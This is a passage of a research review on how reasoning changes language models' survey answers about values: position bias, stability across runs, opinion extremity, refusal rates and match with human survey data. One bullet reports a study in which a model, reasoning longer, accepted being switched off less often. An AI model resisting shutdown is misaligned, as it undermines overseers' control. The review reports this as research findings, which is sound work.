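The researchers also note that larger models give more extreme ratings, which can lower the spread simply because a rating at the end of the scale can move in only one direction. If a model always answered 5, the top rating, and reasoning moved some of those answers to 4, the spread would rise even if the model's opinion had become more moderate but no less firm.

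A model may still write out reasoning when reasoning is turned off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models keep producing visible reasoning under no-thinking controls, and do so more as questions become more open, from yes-or-no to multiple choice to free answers. Models have little room to do this when they must answer with a single digit. Where it does happen, the two conditions differ less than intended, so the measured effect of reasoning is probably too small.

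### The same choice with the options swapped

Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. They showed every pair twice, swapping which portfolio came first. A model that cares only about the portfolios should pick the same one both times, and so give the other letter the second time. The researchers describe the choice with this equation:

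$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \alpha + \kappa\,(V_A - V_B)$$

*V*, a portfolio's value to the model, is its expected return minus a penalty for risk. The position bias, *α*, is the advantage the first option gets from its place or label. The scale, *κ*, sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice, so a larger *κ* makes choices more predictable.

The main experiment limited answers to a single token. In an appendix, four small open models explained their reasoning before choosing. The table gives the estimates for these models, and its middle column converts *α* into the chance of choosing the first option when both options are worth the same.

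| Model | Position bias *α*, direct → reasoning | First option chosen between equals | Scale *κ*, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 → 2.628 | 54% → 93% | 0.039 → 0.182 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 → 1.520 | 59% → 82% | 0.098 → 0.237 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 → 2.134 | 67% → 89% | 0.249 → 0.260 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 → −1.141 | 58% → 24% | 0.311 → 0.608 |

After reasoning, all four models chose more predictably, and in three of them the pull towards the first option became much stronger. Both can happen because *α* and *κ* are separate terms, so reasoning can raise repeat stability and lower prompt stability in the same model. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B chooses between two equally good portfolios, the chance that it picks the same one both times the researcher sends the same prompt rises from 50% with direct answering to 87% after reasoning. If the researcher swaps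 the options the second time, that chance falls from 50% to 13%, because after reasoning the model nearly always picks the option in the same position.

The larger *κ* gave the portfolios' merits more weight, but not enough to offset the larger *α*. The ratio *α*/*κ* is how much more valuable the second option must be before the model is indifferent between the two. For Llama, it rose from about 4.5 points to 14.4, where one point equals one percentage point of return, ignoring risk. The returns on offer ranged only from 2% to 18%. The ratio also rose for Ministral (3.9 to 6.4) and Gemma (2.9 to 8.2).

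Qwen3 8B's bias changed sign with reasoning, but this is weaker evidence because the bias also changed sign without reasoning (from 0.305 to about −1) when the researchers drew a different set of portfolio pairs. The other three models' estimates barely depended on the set. The appendix gives no standard errors for the biases after reasoning. The models are also small, so leading models may behave differently.

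Position matters most when a model has little reason to prefer either option. In a separate analysis of direct answers from seven open models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model chose the same position in both layouts. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs where one portfolio had both higher return and higher risk, and in 42% of pairs built to be equally attractive. A value item on which a model is close to neutral resembles the equally attractive pairs. If position has a similar effect there, a model's rating of the festival could depend on whether "strongly agree" comes first or last in the list, and reasoning could strengthen that dependence.

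### Where reasoning steadied the answers

Some results do show more stable answers with reasoning. Verdicts were slightly more uniform across demographic versions of a scenario in three of Madur's five models, and Zhang and colleagues found lower sensitivity to context. Both results concern prompt stability, so neither conflicts with the drop in repeat stability that Kour and colleagues report. Madur also compares majority verdicts, which removes much of the run-to-run variation.

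But reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from irrelevant details, as Kim and Flanigan's results on social pressure showed. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that thinking mode made small Qwen3 models more sensitive to emotional manipulation. The longer they thought, the more emotional words they used and the more their decisions shifted.

A model can build its reasoning around an emotional appeal, as it can around a claim about expert opinion. Position bias is harder to explain this way, since a model comparing two portfolios has no obvious reason to discuss which came first. Perhaps models tend to consider the first option first and build their case around it, but none of these studies tested that.

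Researchers may also want more varied answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models simulate individual survey respondents, and thinking mode brought the variance of the simulated answers closer to that of the real ones. For Gemma 4, the ratio of simulated to real variance rose from 0.83 to 0.93. But this is variation between simulated people, which a model could produce even if each person's answers stayed the same in every run.

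### What averaging over many runs repairs

The standard error of an item's average is its spread divided by the square root of the number of runs. In the invented festival example, the item spread was 0.84 with direct answering and 1.19 with reasoning, so reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 71 runs with direct answering and 143 with reasoning. With five runs, as in POBs, the standard errors would be 0.38 and 0.53. A researcher who gives both conditions the same small number of runs therefore measures the reasoning condition less precisely, and may mistake the extra noise for a shift in values.

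Value scores are more stable than answers to single items because they average several items, provided that the errors are independent. When a model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, an odd early answer can influence later ones, so the errors cancel less well. Asking each item in a separate conversation avoids this.

Averaging cannot remove a bias that is the same in every run. A thousand runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the portfolios in one order would give a very precise estimate of a choice that depends mostly on position. Showing both orders equally often helps, but averaging the answers still doesn't recover the model's preference. If Llama would choose portfolio X 73% of the time without any effect of position, then with the bias it had after reasoning, it would choose X 97% of the time when X came first and 16% of the time when X came second. The average, 57%, makes a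 clear preference look like near-indifference. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by averaging the log-odds from the two orders, which cancels *α* exactly if the bias is the same in both. The equivalent precaution for rating scales is to list the options in both directions and report the two results separately. PERSIST shuffled the items but always listed the ratings from 1 to 5, so its 250 orders could not reveal or correct this kind of bias.

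The same limit applies to slanted wording. If an item's phrasing pushes most traces towards one side, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the slanted average. Detecting the slant requires paraphrasing the item. In tests without reasoning, Tosato and colleagues found that paraphrasing raised the spread of scores from models with more than 50 billion parameters above the level that shuffling produced.

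The mean can also fall near an answer that the model seldom gives. In the festival example, the mean after reasoning was 3.43, although most traces ended in a 2 or a 4. A user who asks about the festival sees only one run, so they will usually get one of those two answers. Researchers who want to predict what users will see need the distribution of answers across runs as well as the mean.

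## Whether reasoning makes answers more extreme

The POBs survey that supplied the reliability scores is also the most direct test of how extreme the answers are. Kour and colleagues used the ten models' answers to score how strong each model's opinions were and how consistent those opinions were within a topic.

### Measuring strength of opinion and consistency

The Non-Neutrality Index (NNI) is the average extremity of a model's answers on the polarity scale from −1 to 1. For topic *t*, with *p* the polarity of the answer to item *q* in run *r*:

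$$\text{NNI}_t = \operatorname{mean}_{q}\,\operatorname{mean}_{r}\,|p_{q,r}|$$

Refusals count as 0, the same as neutral answers. The Topical Consistency Index (TCI) measures topic stability. It averages each item's answers over the runs and subtracts the standard deviation of those averages from 1:

$$\text{TCI}_t = 1 - \operatorname{SD}_{q}(\bar{p}_q)$$

Suppose a model answers four invented items twice each, with negative numbers favouring tradition and positive ones favouring change.

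| Item | Two answers | Average distance from 0 | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town should pay for its old festivals | −1, −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Schools should teach local folk songs | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shops should close on traditional holidays | Neutral, refused | 0 | 0 |
| Old buildings should make way for housing | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The NNI is the mean of the third column, 0.50. The standard deviation of the last column is 0.41, so the TCI is 0.59. On the housing item, the model switched sides between runs, which counts as having an opinion under the NNI but as neutrality under the TCI.

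A model that picked among the five graded options at random would have an NNI of 0.60, so a high value doesn't prove that a model has strong views. The models in POBs repeated their answers far too reliably to be guessing. On the Political Compass Test, by contrast, random answers average out to the centre and look like moderation, as Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), who reconstructed the test's scoring, point out in *Navigating the digital spectrum*.

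### From direct answers to reasoning

The table below lists the models in order of their NNI under the direct prompt. Each cell gives the scores for direct answering, reasoning and self-reflection, in that order.

| Model | NNI | TCI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 → 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.36 → 0.45 → 0.47 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.69 → 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.42 → 0.51 → 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.65 → 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.45 → 0.48 → 0.52 |
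| Mistral Large | 0.55 → 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.56 → 0.58 |
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 0.51 → 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.57 → 0.57 → 0.62 |
| Granite 3 8B | 0.47 → 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.56 → 0.57 → 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 → 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.54 → 0.49 → 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.43 → 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.51 → 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 → 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.61 → 0.59 → 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.36 → 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.57 → 0.61 |

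With reasoning, non-neutrality rose in six of the ten models and fell in four, and the average rose only from 0.53 to 0.56. Three of the rises were 0.02 or less. Most of the large changes were towards the average. Non-neutrality fell in the two models where it had been highest and rose sharply in Qwen 2.5, where it had been lowest. GPT-4o went from below the average to above it. The range across models narrowed from 0.36–0.79 to 0.44–0.69.

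Regression to the mean may explain some of this. A model with an unusually high or low score under one prompt will tend to get a more ordinary score under another, because part of the first score came from chance or from quirks of that prompt. Chance variation between runs should be small, since each score averages about 2,000 answers, but a prompt's wording may affect some models' scores more than others'. A second direct prompt with different wording would show how much scores change without reasoning.

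Regression to the mean can't easily explain the narrower range, however. If both prompts were equally noisy, some models would move toward the extremes as others moved toward the middle. But the standard deviation across the ten models fell from 0.13 when they answered directly to 0.07 when they reasoned first. A test for a change in spread between paired scores gives a *p*-value of about 0.06, so with only ten models, the drop could be due to chance. If it is real, one possible reason the models differed more when answering directly is how often they refused.

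### When a model stops refusing

Because refusals count as 0, the NNI is roughly the share of items a model answers multiplied by the average strength of those answers. A model that answers 60% of items with an average strength of 0.70 has an NNI of 0.42. If reasoning leads it to answer every item with the same average strength, its NNI rises to 0.70 even though its opinions have not become stronger.

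Refusals can lower a model's NNI, so the GPT models' drop in refusals after reasoning could raise their scores. A chart by Kour and colleagues shows how often each model answered on each topic. On abortion, GPT-4 Turbo answered only 9% of the time and took the strongest pro-choice position whenever it did, but its refusals kept its NNI on that topic to about 0.09.

The chart isn't labeled with a prompt, but GPT-4 Turbo's figures fit only the direct prompt. The model answered 59% of the time on average, so its NNI after reasoning, 0.57, would require nearly all those answers to be at an end of the scale. Dividing the direct-prompt NNI by the share of items answered estimates the model's score if it had answered every item, with the extra answers as strong as the rest.

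| Model | Share answered | Direct NNI | Estimated direct NNI without refusals | NNI after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 97% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

Fewer refusals could account for all of GPT-4 Turbo's rise and up to about 0.16 of GPT-4o's 0.19 rise. They explain almost none of Qwen's rise, so its answers did move away from neutral. These estimates are rough because they multiply averages taken over topics, and because the items a model refuses may be the ones on which it would take the strongest positions.

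If average scores become more extreme because a model refuses fewer questions, that still matters to users, who get an opinion on abortion, for example, where they would otherwise have got none. But this is a change in how often the model answers, so a study of whether reasoning makes opinions more extreme should report the share of items answered separately from the strength of the answers.

Longer reasoning can also change whether models attempt factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 models reasoned before answering, and most of the models were allowed to say "I don't know". When the open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, 95% of its new errors on one benchmark were on questions it had previously declined. Longer reasoning can also make a model decline more often. For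 Grok-3 mini, 93% of the errors that disappeared became abstentions.

Refusals may distort comparisons less in newer models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that refusal rates with reasoning on and off differed by at most 1.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. However, declining a request is not quite the same as picking "Refused" from a list of options.

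### Consistency and self-reflection

Models with stronger opinions were less consistent within a topic, with a correlation of about −0.9 between the indices for opinion strength and consistency (TCI). Kour and colleagues see an inherent tension between expressing strong opinions and being consistent, but much of the correlation follows from how the TCI is calculated. A model that is neutral on every item has the maximum TCI of 1. A model whose average positions on four items are −0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 has a TCI of 0.59. If it takes the same sides more strongly, at −1, −1, 0 and 1, its TCI drops to 0.17.

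The two models whose non-neutrality (NNI) fell most, Llama 3.3 70B and Granite 3.2, also gained most in consistency (TCI), 0.09 each, as expected from the arithmetic. Qwen 2.5 is more informative because its NNI rose by 0.18 while its TCI barely moved. Its stronger answers were probably mostly on the side it already favoured on each topic, or on the six topics that have no opposing sides and aren't counted in the TCI.

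Self-reflection made answers slightly less extreme than reasoning alone, even though the prompt's worked example moves to a more extreme answer, from a slight tax rise to a significant one. Non-neutrality fell by 0.01 to 0.03 in eight of the ten models. The average fall was 0.02, about what would happen if one answer in 30 moved one step towards neutral. Consistency rose in all ten models.

Some individual answers changed much more. After reflecting, DeepSeek 2.5 went from disagreeing that businesses should mainly maximise profits for shareholders to strongly agreeing. Granite 3.2 went from strongly agreeing that the community's well-being matters more than the individual's to disagreeing. About 8% of Llama 3.2 3B's answers changed by at least 1 on the polarity scale, as did almost none of GPT-4o's.

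### Whether longer reasoning hardens a view

Within a single trace, a model's stated view tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly six other or identical models expressed a belief at successive steps of their reasoning. They then fitted a line that predicts the change in belief from the belief before it:

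$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{before}} + \epsilon$$

The score is the slope, *β₁*. A rational reasoner can't predict which way further reasoning will move its belief, because it would already have adjusted for any change it could predict, so the slope should be 0. With chain-of-thought, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and system prompt gave a positive slope. The average slope was 0.103 on contested questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and 0.037 on forecasting questions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking didn't reliably reduce the slope on the contested questions.

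If beliefs above 0.5 tend to rise and those below it tend to fall, a slope of 0.103 would move a belief of 0.60 to about 0.61 after one step and, if the pattern held at every step, to about 0.66 after five. But the point where beliefs switch from falling to rising depends on *β₀*, so the slope alone doesn't show that it is at the neutral 0.5.

Errors in GPT-4o's ratings are unlikely to have produced the positive slopes. A rating that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, and this regression to the mean pushes the slope below 0.

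The POBs results don't contradict this, because the two studies measure change from different starting points. A trace may open by weighing both sides, and so start out milder than the model's direct answer. It could then become more extreme step by step and still end milder than the direct answer, as Llama 3.3 70B did on average.

Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of entrenchment in gpt-oss-20b on factual questions. In one trace, the model guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and ended up "fairly sure" of a wrong date. Across the wrong answers they examined on one benchmark, the final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort, so a larger share of the longer, high-effort traces came after the model had first guessed its answer. Value items have no correct answer to check a guess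 against, so the same process would look like a firm opinion.

Other experiments show no general hardening:

- *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when they get evidence against it. Nearly all of them showed confirmation bias, but thinking mode reduced it in Qwen3-32B.
- *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked models questions such as whether they minded being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers accepting it fell from 60% to 47%, and its language became more emotional. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1. Most of the other safety questions showed flat or noisy trends.
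- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 285 prompts in which a model could put protecting one party ahead of comparing the physical consequences. Adding reasoning that favoured protection made that choice more likely, yet several models made it less often at higher thinking effort. No trend held for every model.

### Newer models

The ten models in POBs date from 2024 and early 2025. The best evidence on newer ones comes from Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, who wrote 18 dilemmas that set two values against each other, such as tradition and innovation. Each model chose A or B 40 times per dilemma, and the researchers swapped the labels in half of the draws. Their extremity index is

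$$E = \operatorname{mean}_i\; 2\,|P_i - 0.5|$$

where *Pᵢ* is the share of draws in which the model chose a given side of dilemma *i*. The index is 1 if a model always chooses the same side and 0 if it splits evenly. It measures how one-sided repeated choices are, so a mild preference that always wins scores as high as a passionate one.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Draws in which the model reasoned |
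|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 100% |

The two models that reasoned in most draws became less one-sided. Opus 4.8 hardly changed, but it rarely reasoned even at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5 also stayed flat, between 0.93 and 0.96, across five effort levels, but it reasoned in at most 22% of draws and had little room to rise. By contrast, the small models that Buchanan and Foster tested made more predictable investment choices after reasoning.

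A low score on this index can also be an artefact. If a model always answers "B", swapping the labels makes it choose each side half the time, so its extremity score is 0. When run through software that restricted its reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked "B" in 95% of draws and so scored 0.06. It scored 0.63 through the provider's own interface with reasoning on. The two scores alone would make it look as if reasoning had turned a neutral model into an opinionated one.

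Won and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many dilemmas a model answers with the same letter under both label orders. With reasoning on, that number fell in all three Claude models. That drop should raise the index, so letter bias doesn't explain why Sonnet and Haiku became less one-sided.

Whether stronger answers are a fault depends on how the model is used. Kour and colleagues want business chatbots to stay neutral on controversial topics. For researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, answers can be too mild. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that such simulated respondents chose the ends of the scale an average of 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 points more often.

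## Agreement with human survey answers

Researchers compare models with human survey data for two purposes. Some let a model answer as itself to see whose values its answers resemble. Others simulate respondents by describing a person in the prompt and asking for that person's answer. Reasoning may help with one purpose and not the other, so the two kinds of study should be considered separately.

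### Four small models on the World Values Survey

Libovický had models answer as themselves, using 143 questions from the World Values Survey. The study left out questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably decline to answer, and made others less personal ("human life" instead of "your life"). Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered the questionnaire in English, German and Czech, with all the questions in one conversation. Libovický varied the prompt (direct or chain-of-thought) and the decoding (greedy or sampled), and counted each sampled conversation as one respondent. The comparison data came from the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China.

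The study measured the distance between model and population in three ways.

**Mean squared difference** (MSD) is the average, across questions, of the squared gap between the model's average answer and the population's, with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the model averages 3.70 on the festival item and a national sample averages 3.20. These become 0.675 and 0.55 after rescaling, so the squared gap is about 0.016. An MSD of 0.022 is equivalent to a gap of about 0.6 points on every five-point item.

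**KL divergence** compares whole distributions, so it can detect a difference that averages hide. If half a population strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, a model that always answered "neutral" would have an MSD of 0 and a very large KL divergence. With *M(a)* as the share of the model's answers that fall on option *a* and *H(a)* as the share of people's answers:

$$D_{KL}(M \,\|\, H) = \sum_a M(a) \ln \frac{M(a)}{H(a)}$$

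If a model agrees in 80% of runs, is neutral in 15% and disagrees in 5%, while people split 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence is 0.20. Swapping the two distributions changes it to 0.25.

**Self-correlation distance**, which Libovický introduced, compares the correlations between answers to different questions in human and model data. For example, wanting to keep old festivals and wanting folk songs taught in schools might correlate at 0.3 among people and 0.9 across a model's runs. Each pair of questions appears twice in a correlation table, so the two tables differ by 0.6 in two cells, and the distance is the square root of the summed squares, 0.85. The same calculation on a single table gives its correlation norm, which measures how strongly its answers correlate with one another.

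The published norms must involve some rescaling that the paper doesn't describe. In a table for 143 questions, the 1s on the diagonal alone would give a norm of about 12, yet the norm for American respondents is 1.66. The published figures can be compared with one another but not with the 0.85 above.

These are the results for the English questionnaire with sampling, compared with American respondents. Each cell goes from the bare number to reasoning first.

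| Model | MSD | KL divergence | Correlation norm | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.073 → 0.059 | 2.99 → 1.47 | 0.90 → 1.70 | 1.26 → 1.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 → 0.022 | 0.77 → 0.26 | 1.77 → 2.80 | 1.17 → 1.62 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.059 → 0.125 | 0.72 → 0.97 | 2.55 → 2.97 | 1.56 → 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.074 → 0.062 | 1.27 → 1.13 | 3.33 → 1.52 | 2.13 → 1.25 |
| Americans against the five other countries | 0.009 to 0.046 | 0.07 to 0.41 | 1.66 (Americans) | 0.78 to 0.95 |

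Reasoning moved three models' average answers closer to those of Americans and moved EuroLLM's much further away. After reasoning, Mistral's MSD was 0.022, about the same as the gap between two Western countries. Its KL divergence of 0.26 is a little above the range for pairs of Western countries (0.07 to 0.22) but smaller than the gap between Americans and Iranians.

With greedy decoding, reasoning had the opposite effect on MSD from the one it had with sampling in three of the four models. Mistral got much worse (0.094 to 0.188), as did Qwen (0.082 to 0.199), while EuroLLM improved (0.165 to 0.130). Only Llama improved under both kinds of decoding. Greedy decoding produces a single conversation, so one line of reasoning decides each answer and stays in the context for later questions. Sampling averages over many conversations, so one unusual line of reasoning matters less. That could explain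 why Mistral and Qwen got worse with greedy decoding, but not why EuroLLM improved.

### Good averages with rigid answers

After reasoning, Mistral came closest to Americans on MSD and KL divergence, but its answers were far more strongly correlated with one another than theirs, with a norm of 2.80 against 1.66. Its self-correlation distance rose to 1.62, while no two countries in the study are more than 0.95 apart. Libovický concludes that such setups reach good averages by producing typical cases, and so miss how loosely real people's opinions are correlated. A researcher who used the model's runs in place of respondents to test whether religious people are also prouder of their country would find a much stronger link than the survey does.

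Asking the questions in a single conversation may cause part of this. With reasoning, the model's earlier justifications remain in its context, so a defence of national pride at the start of a run can still influence answers 50 questions later. But Qwen's norm fell from 3.33 to 1.52 with reasoning, so the extra text doesn't always make the answers more consistent.

When newer models play respondents, their answers to different items also correlate too strongly. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found a median correlation between items of 0.36 for language models, against 0.22 for 263 people. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the model's answers to an item typically varied about half as much as people's, and its answers on topics that people treat as separate followed one general direction. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work in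 which neither describing a person in the prompt nor further training on survey data reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. None of these results isolates the effect of reasoning, but they suggest that the rigidity isn't limited to four small models from 2023 and 2024.

### Testing the advice to prompt for reasoning

Libovický recommends prompting for reasoning, drawing at least 100 samples, and using several measures, including self-correlation distance. However, reasoning improved all three measures for only one of the four models, Qwen. Llama improved on two and barely changed on the third. Mistral improved on MSD and KL divergence but became more rigid, and EuroLLM got worse on all three.

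The results in the other languages weaken the advice further. With reasoning, Mistral's KL divergence from American answers fell sharply in English but rose in German (0.56 to 0.81) and Czech (0.41 to 0.47). EuroLLM got worse in German and better in Czech. Qwen's KL divergence improved in both languages, though its MSD in Czech rose slightly, from 0.041 to 0.048.

The evidence for sampling is stronger. In all eight English comparisons with American data, sampling gave a lower MSD than greedy decoding with the same prompt. It also gave a lower KL divergence in seven of the eight, although the paper's text describes the sampled KL values as often two to three times higher. MSD took about 100 samples to stabilize and KL divergence several hundred, whereas most of the earlier studies Libovický lists used one to ten.

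Libovický says that direct prompts may underestimate how well models align with survey data, because reasoning prompts gave a closer match. This assumes that the closer match measures the model's values more accurately. If the question is whether a model's values resemble those of Americans, choosing the prompt that maximises the resemblance biases the result towards finding one. The paper's better reason for using reasoning prompts is that chatbot users usually get several sentences instead of a single digit. That reason would hold even if reasoning had moved every model further from the survey data.

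The best setup can also depend on which of the two common measures a study uses, MSD or KL divergence. Across all languages and countries, the two correlated at 0.83 for Mistral but only 0.28 for Llama, so two studies of Llama that reported different measures could reach different conclusions.

### Predicting the answers of described people

Ahnert and colleagues ran the largest comparison of answer methods, with 32 million simulated responses. Each prompt described a real survey respondent, with details such as party identification, ideology and home state. The system prompt gave the model the role of a political scientist, and the model had to predict that person's answer. Correctly predicting that a strong Republican in Texas voted for Donald Trump is evidence that the model knows about American voters, but not evidence of its own preferences.

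The data came from four surveys. Three supplied one question each, on how the respondent had voted (the United States in 2016, Germany in 2017 and 2025). The fourth, a 2021 American panel, supplied seven agree-disagree questions about social and cultural change. There were eight different open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The two Qwen3 models were also run with thinking mode on and counted separately, for a total of ten.

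The researchers scored predictions for individuals with macro-averaged F1. For each answer option, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that option that are correct with the share of people who chose it that the model identifies. Averaging over the options gives small and large parties equal weight. The table gives each method's gain in F1 over plain first-token reading, from a regression that accounts for the model and the option format. The last column gives the agreement across option wordings and orders (1 is perfect) for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters.

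| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | US opinions 2021 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| First token, options only | 0.082 | 0.051 | 0.066 | −0.032 | 0.53 |
| First token after a fixed phrase | 0.013 | 0.069 | 0.059 | −0.021 | 0.32 |
| JSON choice | 0.148 | 0.242 | 0.218 | 0.015 | 0.74 |
| JSON reasoning, then choice | 0.138 | 0.219 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.69 |
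| JSON percentage for each option | 0.118 | 0.233 | 0.216 | 0.011 | 0.60 |
| Free text, then a classified choice | 0.127 | 0.215 | 0.184 | 0.037 | 0.76 |
| Free text, then percentages | 0.114 | 0.212 | 0.177 | 0.018 | 0.69 |

Adding a reasoning field to the JSON made predictions slightly worse on the three vote questions, by 0.010 to 0.023, and better on the opinion questions, by 0.037. On the votes, the difference between the two JSON methods is small compared with the gap between either and first-token reading. On plain accuracy, reasoning was also slightly ahead for the 2016 American vote (0.110 against 0.102), so the losses on votes depend partly on the metric.

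Reasoning helped most on the opinion questions, which the models could hardly predict to begin with. Even after reasoning, the estimated F1 for the regression's reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, is about 0.16, while guessing evenly among the five options would score up to 0.20.

Turning on thinking mode in Qwen3 32B likewise lowered F1 on the votes, by 0.031 to 0.058, and raised it on the opinions, by 0.036. In Qwen3 8B, F1 didn't change for the 2016 vote, fell by 0.030 and 0.021 for the German votes, and rose by 0.028 on the opinions. These figures pool all eight methods. The methods that read token probabilities produced more invalid answers in reasoning models, and invalid answers count as wrong, so part of the loss on votes may come from how the answers were extracted.

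The split may occur because a description with party identification nearly determines how someone votes. Reasoning then adds little and can introduce considerations that lead the model away from the obvious answer. Predicting a view on social change takes more inference. But only one survey, of 500 people, used agree-disagree questions, so the split could also come from the topic or the sample.

Reasoning looked better when Ahnert and colleagues compared the distribution of answers within groups, such as women or residents of one state. Answering in JSON with reasoning matched people more closely than answering in JSON without it on three of the four surveys, all but the 2016 American vote. Having the model write a percentage for each option matched people most consistently. A choice without reasoning may suit researchers filling in one person's missing answer, while percentages suit those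 estimating the spread of opinion in a group.

The agreement scores don't show that reasoning makes answers more robust to wording. In large models, the JSON choice with reasoning scored slightly below the same format without reasoning. Model size mattered far more, since the same two methods scored 0.49 and 0.48 in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and below 0.20 in the smallest. The researchers add that perfect agreement isn't necessarily the goal, because a short description doesn't fully determine how a real person would answer.

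### Other comparisons with people

Reasoning hasn't helped much in other comparisons either, though most of them cover more than values. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys, and had 45 models predict how a group would split between the options. A score of 100 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than predicting an even split. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the highest score, 40.80, while its entry labelled 4,000, presumably the budget of reasoning tokens, scored 39.46. Overall, larger models did better, but more computation at answering time didn't help.

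*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models matched human choices less closely when they reasoned before answering. Ten models simulated a 2010 experiment in which 52 young Koreans chose instant noodles under 12 promotions. The correlation between the models' and people's patterns of choice was 0.759 with no written reasoning, 0.722 with free reasoning and 0.692 when the prompt structured the reasoning. The distance between the distributions, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, rose from 0.264 to 0.286 and 0.290.

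The researchers suggest that a reasoning trace commits the model to one justification and so narrows the range of its answers. They didn't measure this narrowing separately, and Kour and colleagues and Tosato and colleagues both found more variation with reasoning when they studied repeated answers. Moon and colleagues also say reasoning had the largest effect of the three prompt features they varied, but changing the description of the person from prose to JSON made a bigger difference on both measures.

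Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, compared models' ratings of robot behaviour with people's and found that chain-of-thought lowered the agreement. They suspect that people answer such questions by intuition, so there is no chain of logic for the model to recover. People may also answer survey items about values, such as the importance of family, by intuition, in which case written reasoning would be a poor imitation of how they answer.

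### Training models to reason towards someone's opinions

In all the experiments so far in this section, the researchers took an already trained model and added a prompt or switched on a setting. Neither change pushes the reasoning towards people's answers. Training can do so directly, by rewarding a model whenever its reasoning ends in the answer a particular person gave.

In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents. The prompt gave only the country, so the model had to learn the person's or party's views from their answers. In the first stage of training, the model imitated arguments, most of them written by a larger model, that were paired with the actual answers. In the second, it wrote several rationales and answers for each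 question. Each attempt earned 1 point for matching the actual answer and up to 1 more for the right format, and lost 0.01 for each token by which the rationale missed a target length. The method then reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that question.

The researchers tested the models on questions that weren't in the training data. The table shows macro-averaged F1 in percent, after imitation alone and then after adding rewards.

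| Model | Swiss candidates | German parties | US respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 → 66.9 | 49.0 → 52.5 | 42.8 → 40.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.1 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 49.4 | 35.1 → 38.4 |
| Magistral 24B | 67.6 → 70.7 | 51.9 → 53.2 | 39.2 → 45.4 |

Adding rewards helped in eight of nine cases, by 1 to 7 points. This shows that rewarding the right answers works better than imitation alone, but the paper's title claims more than that. Both stages train the model to write a rationale first, and none of the comparisons uses the same reward training without the rationale, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain depends on reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained matched versions with and without reasoning and found that reasoning kept a model's opinions closer to the proportions in its training data.

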